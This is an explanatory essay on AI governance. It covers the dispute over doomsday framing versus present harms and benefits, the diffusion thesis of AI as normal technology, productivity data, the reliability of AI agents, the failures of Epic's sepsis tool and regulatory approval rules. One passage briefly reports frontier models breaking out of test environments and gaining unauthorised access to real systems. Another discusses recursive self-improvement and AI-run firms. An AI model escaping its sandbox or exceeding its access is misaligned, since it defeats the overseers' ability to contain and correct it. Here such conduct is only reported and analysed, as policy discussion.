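# Governing AI so that its benefits are realised, and the criticism of doomsday framing

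## What is the dispute about, and how did it arise?

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, regulators, technical standards, public spending and companies' internal rules. Suppose a government has a fixed budget for this work and receives three bids, so funding one leaves less for the others. One agency wants to test the most capable new models for catastrophic dangers, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Another wants investigators to pursue harm from AI already in use, such as voice cloning used to defraud pensioners or software that wrongly refuses welfare claims. Hospitals and schools want help using AI well, which means training staff, organising records and checking that products work for their own patients and pupils.

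People who work on AI disagree sharply about that choice and about what AI governance is for. Some argue that talk of AI ending humanity crowds out the ordinary institutional work of putting useful AI to use, sharing its gains and stopping the harm it does now. Others argue that preventing catastrophe should take priority, and still others that the two aims do not compete.

The work of preventing AI's present harms overlaps with the work of realising its benefits, so the two compete for officials' time less than they might seem to. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. An official who caught that fault beforehand would have both prevented a present harm and helped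 hospitals use AI well.

Rules can be harder to reconcile than spending. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a dilemma over access to powerful AI. Keeping it in few hands might help contain a system that people could not otherwise control, but it also concentrates the market. Releasing models openly spreads the means of defence, but might make such a system harder to contain. They doubt that a compromise between the two policies would work.

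### Terms

An institution is any lasting arrangement that shapes what people do with AI, such as a regulator, a court, a standards body or a hospital's purchasing rules. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) quotes. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, that need not threaten humanity's survival. Writers set the threshold for "catastrophe" at different points, so their estimates may not be comparable. Doomsday framing means presenting AI mainly as a possible cause of extinction or something close to it, whether or not the warning is correct.

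Present harms come from AI systems already in use and include fraud, wrongful decisions, discrimination and job loss. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms.

The central concept in the debate about benefits is diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through firms, public services and households. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from three earlier steps: invention, which produces a new method, such as the large language model; innovation, which turns the method into a product; and adoption, which is one person's or one firm's decision to use it.

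| Policy term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante regulation | Rules that apply before anyone uses a product | A health regulator must approve a diagnostic device |
| Ex post regulation | Rules that apply after harm | A patient sues over a faulty diagnosis |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised trial of a product under relaxed or adapted rules, for a limited time | A few clinics try an AI prescribing tool for a year (engineers also use "sandbox" for a sealed computer environment) |
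| Regulatory capture | The process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates | Licence conditions that only the largest firms can meet |
| Resilience | A society's capacity, built up beforehand, to limit damage and keep functioning when shocks occur | Laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Nonproliferation | Policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI | Licences to build models, or a ban on models that anyone can download |
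| No-regret policy | A policy worth having whichever view of AI's future proves right | Protection for whistleblowers |

### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves at least three separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, whether talking about it has bad effects, and what institutions should do. Participants often argue as if answering one settled the others.

Estimates of likelihood vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures have no sound basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but for AI risk there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. The philosopher Huw Price argues in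 *Big bang, low bar* (2023) that the larger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for a society to take a risk seriously. On that principle, the lack of a reliable figure is no reason to ignore the risk.

Whether doomsday talk does damage is a separate question from whether it is true. The BMJ piece raises the concern that catastrophe sells too well, making privacy or misinformation look trivial by comparison. A warning's popularity is also weak evidence of its truth. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

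People who agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is may still disagree about policy. When an AI researcher's warning of human extinction reached an enormous audience in September 2026, the Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026) complained that it left out what people should do about it. Someone who accepts the warning might want a ban, a treaty, a slower pace or better defences. People can also agree about AI's economic effects and disagree about its safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument that AI will change the labour market slowly but rejects their argument on safety, because he thinks AI's risks can emerge without even its developers foreseeing them.

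### From 2016 to 2026

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo (2016), who had helped organise four White House workshops that year, made the complaint in nearly its present form in *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals, courts and police forces. There were no agreed methods for assessing how those systems affected people over time. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations but told doctors to send home patients with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study the whole setting of a system, including the history behind its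 data, and wanted funders to pay for that work. They gave concrete examples of faulty systems, but their claim that fear of the future caused the neglect rested on their own view of the field, without a count of papers or grants.

The dispute became widely known in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that the risks worth attention were "real and here now". On 30 May, a 22-word statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did company executives. The linguist Emily Bender compared the executives to people shouting "Look a monster!" to distract from data theft and bias, the Columbia Journalism Review (2023) reported.

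An editorial in the journal *Nature* followed in June, objecting that doomsday talk helped technology firms and shut other voices out of the debate. It ended by calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). In August, the doctoral students Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that the extinction threat was real and that people should discuss present harms too.

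The fear that safety rules would mean losing AI's benefits grew a year later during the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor say an organised sceptical camp emerged during that fight. The bill's opponents included companies with money at stake, as well as scholars and advocates of progress who, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, mostly thought the state was overstepping its authority by acting on premises they did not share.

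In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gave the sceptics a developed worldview. It counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades, because organisations change slowly however capable the models are, and they want governments to build resilience and reject nonproliferation. The forecasting group AI Futures Project replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their theses. Two of these are especially important to the dispute: that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that governments may give "speculative" risks a lower priority.

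Events in 2026 then spread the argument beyond journals. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

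Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Hubinger publicly agreed, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Earlier departures had drawn much less notice. Lichtenberg counts 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Part of the difference may be that majorities of Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime.

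Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the call within nine hours. The leaders of the largest laboratories were now publicly giving warnings that had previously come mostly from researchers and departing staff.

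### Who stands where

Analysts sort the participants in different ways. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts them by whether they see the technology as a mirage, as normal, or as an emerging autonomous power. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, groups them by the stories that drive governments, which are about catastrophe, a race with China and, less prominently, markets. Sorting people by the bid they would fund first is rougher, and several belong in more than one group.

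People who put catastrophe first agree on the danger but disagree about the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced research. Amodei wants development to continue at a slower pace. Earlier in the year, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he told readers to "avoid doomerism", meaning both fatalism and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. They also disagree about who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and for that reason objects to letting the leading company set the pace. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, is similarly suspicious. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him on OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals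 for mandatory outside audits.

Critics who put AI's present harms first disagree over whether warnings of catastrophe are false or just given too much priority. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) argue in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* that "doomers" and "boosters" share a belief that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, accepts that there are genuine safety concerns but rejects extinction claims as unsubstantiated. The American left divided publicly over the issue in September 2026. On the same day, The Intercept published Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) and The Nation published David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.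 In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Leigh Phillips (2026) disagreed with the many on the left who dismiss such alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the technology's power and so helps the firms that sell it.

Some who put AI's benefits first worry that regulation would weaken their country's power. "We can't pause," said the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, "because the Chinese won't pause." Others in this group distrust talk of a race with China as much as they distrust the safety agenda. The Internet Governance Project sees one global market in which Chinese and American firms both drive progress. It blames the US government's erratic handling of new models in June and July 2026 on the conflict between the official narratives about the race and about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor only partly fit this group. They oppose licences for model developers, but they call regulation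 versus diffusion a "false tradeoff". They also think that if AI is normal technology, inequality, discrimination and surveillance matter far more than catastrophe.

A person's hostility to doomsday framing is a poor guide to their view of regulation. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, warned that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also dared the laboratories to slow down without waiting for government, and said that a refusal would expose their call as a bid for "regulatory capture". Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, used the same term about the companies in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, but she was asking for stricter enforcement, with the companies held liable under existing law.

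Brauner and Chan reject the choice between addressing AI's current problems and preventing extinction, arguing that work on the first could also help with the second. Kapoor and Narayanan agree only in part. They see a real conflict between the two camps over nonproliferation, but agreement on transparency rules, auditing and safe harbours, which are legal protections for researchers who test models for safety. They note that the US federal government has taken no concrete action even where the camps agree.

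## Why do AI's benefits not arrive on their own?

A hospital or a school can open a capable AI model in a web browser, often at no charge, but it may still need public help to benefit from one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone first has to turn the model into a product that works on a ward or in a classroom, staff have to learn to use it, and the institution usually has to reorganise work around it. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers.

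### Four stages, and what slows each

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their stages of invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion from an older theory of how new technologies spread. Narayanan gave software examples of them in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers. The example in the last row is his speculation, because he thinks that stage has hardly begun.

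| Stage | Example from software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models get better at writing code | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; hardware is scarce or costly |
| Innovation | Companies build coding agents, programs that write and test code with little supervision | Safety testing, unwritten knowledge, erratic behaviour |
| Adoption | Programmers try the agents and find out how to use them well | Time to learn, worries about privacy and liability |
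| Diffusion | Firms write software tailored to each team instead of buying one product for everyone | Reorganising work; changing laws and norms |

Invention can stall when researchers follow fashion. For decades, most of them ignored neural networks, the method behind today's AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from putting it to use, so their timetable would hold even if invention sped up without limit.

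Innovation takes longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Epic's faulty sepsis tool shows why such products need so much testing. It predicted sepsis partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. This made the tool look accurate on old records, but on a ward it should raise the alarm before the doctor has noticed anything, and so before there is a prescription to detect. Faults like this are hard to spot in a model with many inputs, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a major reason organisations keep to old methods for serious decisions. In 2023 they and their colleagues listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the transformer, the design behind large language models.

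Products also have to learn from use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because safety limited how much harder the conditions could get in each round. In offices, the obstacle is more often tacit knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. A developer may have to gather it separately in each industry, or even each firm, and privacy rules can stop firms from pooling their records.

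Adoption is slow because each worker has to find out which tasks the tool does well. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found signs that this learning takes a one-time effort. Workers who already use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for one task are more likely to use it for others. Clerical workers use it less than its abilities would suggest, and the economists suspect that modest technical skills, compliance rules and concerns about data privacy limit their use.

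The last stage is the slowest because it involves whole organisations. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work in software to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, delivering it and maintaining it. If agents made coding ten times faster and nothing else changed, a project that used to take 100 days would still take about 70. To save more time, a firm has to change how it chooses, checks and takes responsibility for its software.

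Some institutions hardly change at all. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They add that in fields such as law and science, competition can cancel out the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, each lawyer produces more but the dispute isn't resolved any sooner.

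### How factories adopted electricity

The main historical evidence for the thesis is the economic historian Paul David's analysis of electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned gears and belts that carried power through the building, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and kept the rest. They gained little, because work still moved through the building along the same awkward paths.

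Wires could carry electric power to any spot, so an owner could place each machine where the work needed it and arrange the whole factory around a production line. That meant rebuilding, and firms in many industries had to experiment to find out what design worked. They also had to change how they hired and trained people, since workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened in 1882, but electric power had little effect on the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards.

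The comparison with AI is stronger for organisation than for equipment. A factory owner had to buy new machines and often put up a new building, whereas most offices already have the computers staff need to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that new AI features now reach users at once, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think people still have to find new ways to organise work. David's case shows that such a delay can happen, but not how long it will last for AI.

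According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries vary greatly in their capacity to spread innovations through their economies, and that this capacity has a major effect on their growth and power. A country could therefore lead the world in inventing AI and still fall behind another that uses it more widely. Narayanan likewise rejects the idea of a race to build the most capable model, because he argues that no single milestone would unlock the economic gains.

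Surveys from 2025 and 2026 fit Ding's argument. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found large differences in AI use between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the workforce and the mix of firms explain an important share of these gaps. Workers also used AI more where firms had certain management practices and actively encouraged its use. This pattern does not show which came first, because firms may find it easier to encourage staff who are already keen.

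### How much people use AI at work

Estimates of AI's effect on output start with how many hours people use it. In August 2024, a survey by economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of US adults used generative AI. Most used it infrequently, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Out of every 1,000 hours of work, people used AI in 5 to 35. If AI saved a quarter of that time, it saved between 1.25 and 8.75 hours, which would raise labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 0.125% to 0.875%. This estimate was rough even at the time, since the upper figure is seven times the lower, and it is now dated.

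By late 2025 the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI had reached 54.6%, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The newest figures on work come from the same team's quarterly tracker, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis summarised in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| United States | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
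|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The tracker's 4.1% for 2024 is above the top of the earlier range, so the old and new figures do not form one trend. In the tracker, the time people saved was a little over a third of the time they spent using AI, compared with a quarter in the older calculation.

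On the generous assumption that workers spend all the saved time producing more, savings of 2.2% would raise output per hour by about the same percentage. The savings grew by 0.6 percentage points in seven quarters, roughly a third of a point a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated US productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and revised it to 2.4% on 8 December in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On the same assumption, growing use of AI at work would explain about a seventh of that growth. The true share could be smaller, since workers estimate their own savings and may spend the time on a break or on more careful work. It could also be larger, since a survey of workers can miss what software agents do unattended.

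Official US productivity figures do not show whether AI has raised growth either. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. But the faster growth began about three years before ChatGPT appeared, and 2.3% is close to the average since 1947. A comparison between industries is more suggestive. *Mind the Gap*, by Bick and colleagues, reports that industries with more AI use have had faster productivity growth in recent years, by a similar amount in Europe and the United States, but it does not claim that AI was the cause.

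Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow". In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did with generative AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it for their jobs. More than 70% used it in only one out of six occupations, and no single task had a level of use that high. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a good deal in whether they use AI. If learning to use it takes a fixed initial effort, use should deepen as more people make that effort, and the economists expect it to.

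### What markets undersupply

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in complements to automation, which are things that become more valuable as automation spreads. Their examples are training and AI literacy, digitised records and open data (especially the government's own), and a more reliable electricity grid. They expect private firms to underinvest in these public goods because the benefits go to everyone, not only to those who pay.

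The description fits open data best. A city that publishes its planning records in usable form helps builders, lawyers and software firms it has never heard of, and one firm's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. A company that did the same work would find it hard to charge everyone who benefits, so it would do less of it than the benefits justify.

Worker training is a different case because an employer can decide whom to train, but the worker can then take the skill to a rival. An employer who expects this will spend too little on training, particularly in general skills that every other firm could use. A utility can charge for each unit of electricity, but a sturdier grid protects every connected customer, including those who would not have paid for the improvement. Building and running AI models both take power, so a better energy supply helps with both.

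Companies pay for complements when they can recover the cost. For example, OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on tools that give pesticide advice. A village school may be too small a customer to justify this work, and public money could make the most difference in places like this. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for spending on complements but don't estimate what a given sum would achieve, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

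### Has 2026 disproved the thesis?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", so AI can be spreading slowly even though more than a billion people now use it. A company can offer a feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. A year later, in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) still called AI "a rounding error in everyday life", though he based this on his impressions, not survey results.

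Narayanan and Kapoor argued that generative AI might be spreading more slowly than the personal computer did, once hours of use and the high price of early computers are taken into account. In *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a critic on the forum LessWrong says that social media, search engines and smartphones are closer comparisons, and that these took off within years. The critic adds that surveys of adults leave out AI that companies build into their own systems, and that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions more than about AI.

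Software is the hardest case for the thesis. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real-world software engineering appeared modest. That judgement was soon out of date. The critic reports that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing coding agents as "particularly rapidly adopted", but he maintained that the last stage, in which the software industry reorganises itself, had not really started. He may be right, but this makes the thesis hard to test. If the predicted decades all fall in the last stage, fast progress through the earlier stages cannot count against the thesis, and nobody can check the forecast for years.

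The benefits of an AI agent depend partly on its reliability. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task. A firm could safely give the first agent the tasks it does well, but would have to watch the second constantly. Ordinary tests give both the same score. To measure the difference, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

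They also measured whether agents coped with faulty tools and reworded instructions, and whether an agent's stated confidence matched its results. They scored safety separately so that good averages could not hide rare disasters. The safety score covered how often an agent broke the rules and how much harm followed. The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One test set had 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the other had 26 airline customer-service tasks.

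Accuracy rose steeply over those 24 months, but Narayanan puts the rise in overall reliability at only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the general tasks. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of that contrast comes from the scoring, because overall reliability is the average of three parts. One of them, robustness to faults and rewording, was already 0.84 or higher for every agent, so it had little room to rise.

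Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the study, so they were testing their own idea. They chose the measures before running the experiments so that their expectations wouldn't shape the choice. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how they might be wrong. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They also think agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. Little data supports either expectation yet, and companies have released stronger models since the study.

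The results help explain why coding agents spread so fast despite being unreliable. A programmer can review an agent's code before using it, so occasional failures waste time but do limited damage. A customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has no such check, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations in the study. If this difference explains why uptake is fast in some areas and slow in others, better reliability would speed up diffusion in many industries at once, and the forecast of decades would depend partly on a technical problem that developers are trying to solve.

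### What if AI does the research, or runs the firm?

In every historical case, people did the slow work of redesigning products and workplaces, but critics of the thesis argue that AI may eventually do that work itself. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that the leading American laboratories will soon have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of AI workers, all trying to improve AI. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better successor, which then does the same. Similarly, a company run by AI from its first day would have no old habits to unlearn, and it could take customers from companies that did.

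Narayanan and Kapoor's view of self-improvement has shifted a little. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan took the companies' plans seriously and accepted that some form of it was achievable in a laboratory. He noted that the term could cover anything from programs that automatically test small changes to a model, which have existed for years, to a system that replaces the creativity of the world's research community.

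His main reply is that the obstacles to economic change lie outside the laboratory. A new medicine needs clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients, and a more capable model cannot shorten them by making a disease progress faster. AI also has to fit into existing computer systems, and some laws would have to change before people could use it.

This reply is convincing for medicine but less so for work that a computer can check. Narayanan himself expects near-term self-improvement to raise qualities that are easy to verify, such as speed and efficiency. He doubted that AI was near the creativity behind great discoveries, but evidence from mathematics counts against that view. The LessWrong critic cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Fields that don't need to recruit patients or persuade regulators could change much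 faster than medicine.

Narayanan's answer on AI-run firms is mostly about what societies should allow. He says that AI owning companies and hiring and firing people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, even if the AI behaved as intended, and that policy should prevent it. This does not show that such firms would fail in the market. Narayanan and Kapoor do argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, but the critic replies that companies in a race have reason to tolerate errors if that lets them move faster. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

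## Which rules let useful AI into use and keep harmful systems out?

Some of the delay in putting AI to use is deliberate. Medical regulators, for example, hold some products back until they have been tested. A regulator can err by approving a system that does harm or by blocking one that would have helped. For a given quality of evidence, a stricter standard lets fewer harmful systems through but blocks more helpful ones.

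Patients injured by an approved product can complain and sue, but those whom a blocked product would have saved usually never find out. A regulator who responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to block too much.

### Weighing the two errors

Let *p* be the chance that a system works, *B* the benefit if it does, and *H* the harm if it doesn't. A regulator who wants the best result on average should approve the system if

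*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

This is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, the system must have a more than 50% chance of working. If the harm is three times the benefit, the chance must be more than 75%.

In an invented example, experts give a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency a 70% chance of working. It would bring a benefit of 100 if it works and a harm of 300 if it doesn't. The expected benefit is 70 and the expected harm is 90, so the regulator should block the tool even though it probably works.

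A staged trial, in which a few hospitals try the tool first, can solve this problem. Suppose the trial would pass 90% of working tools and 20% of harmful ones. Out of 1,000 tools like this, 700 work and 630 of those pass, while 300 are harmful and 60 of those pass. A tool that passes therefore has a 91% chance of working (630 out of 690), well above the required 75%.

| Decision (invented numbers) | Average result per tool |
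|---|---|
| Approve at once | 70 − 90 = −20 |
| Block | 0 |
| Run a trial and approve the tools that pass | 63 − 18 = 45, minus the cost of the trial |

A trial may harm the patients in it, and everyone else loses the tool's benefit while waiting. Whether the trial is worth these losses depends on how well it separates good tools from harmful ones. If harmful tools passed as often as working ones, the regulator would learn nothing from a pass, and the chance would stay at 70%. With these numbers, approving the tools that pass makes sense only if the trial catches more than 30% of the harmful ones.

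The rule is a simplification. It adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, and it assumes that someone can withdraw a product that turns out badly. It is much less useful where harm might be irreversible, which is one reason licensing frontier models is a separate argument.

### Approval before sale, and what a company's own tests miss

Pre-market approval makes a company produce evidence before it can sell a product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires this for many medical devices, including some software. Approval is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and Epic's sepsis tool shows how a company's own tests can mislead even when the calculations are correct.

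Epic released its sepsis prediction tool in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The tool gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

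| Michigan, December 2018 to October 2019 | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7% of all stays) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis cases the tool missed | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |

The tool's sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, was therefore 33%. It caught 843 cases with 6,971 alerts, so about 12% of them were correct, and staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Some of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. The tool flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 alerts.

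Epic itself reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. This measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random patient with the illness than to a random patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the gap came largely from how sepsis was defined. Epic had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated the illness from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The tool had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said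 Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not useful to patients. An official who checked Epic's calculations but not its definition would have approved the tool.

Results also varied from hospital to hospital, so a good result in one was weak evidence of how the model would perform in another. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two Texas emergency departments, with 7.6% of alerts correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several outside studies.

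In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed some of these criticisms and that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The new version performed better than the old one at every site.

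The tool still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct. The threshold score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The study did not measure whether the tool saved lives.

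A single approval before sale could not have settled these questions. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to test the tool on its own patients. Somebody also has to deal with products already in use. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version, three years after the improved one came out.

### The European Union's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many fields besides medicine. It classifies AI systems mainly by their use and imposes stricter duties on those that pose more risk.

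| Tier | Main duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use the system | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour |
| High-risk | The developer must manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight | Judging whether a person is creditworthy |
| Transparency | Companies must disclose that AI is involved | Chatbots and deepfakes |
| Minimal risk | No specific duties | Spam filters |

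General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have separate rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that a system can be high-risk either because its use is on a list in the Act or because it falls under EU product-safety law, as AI inside a medical device may.

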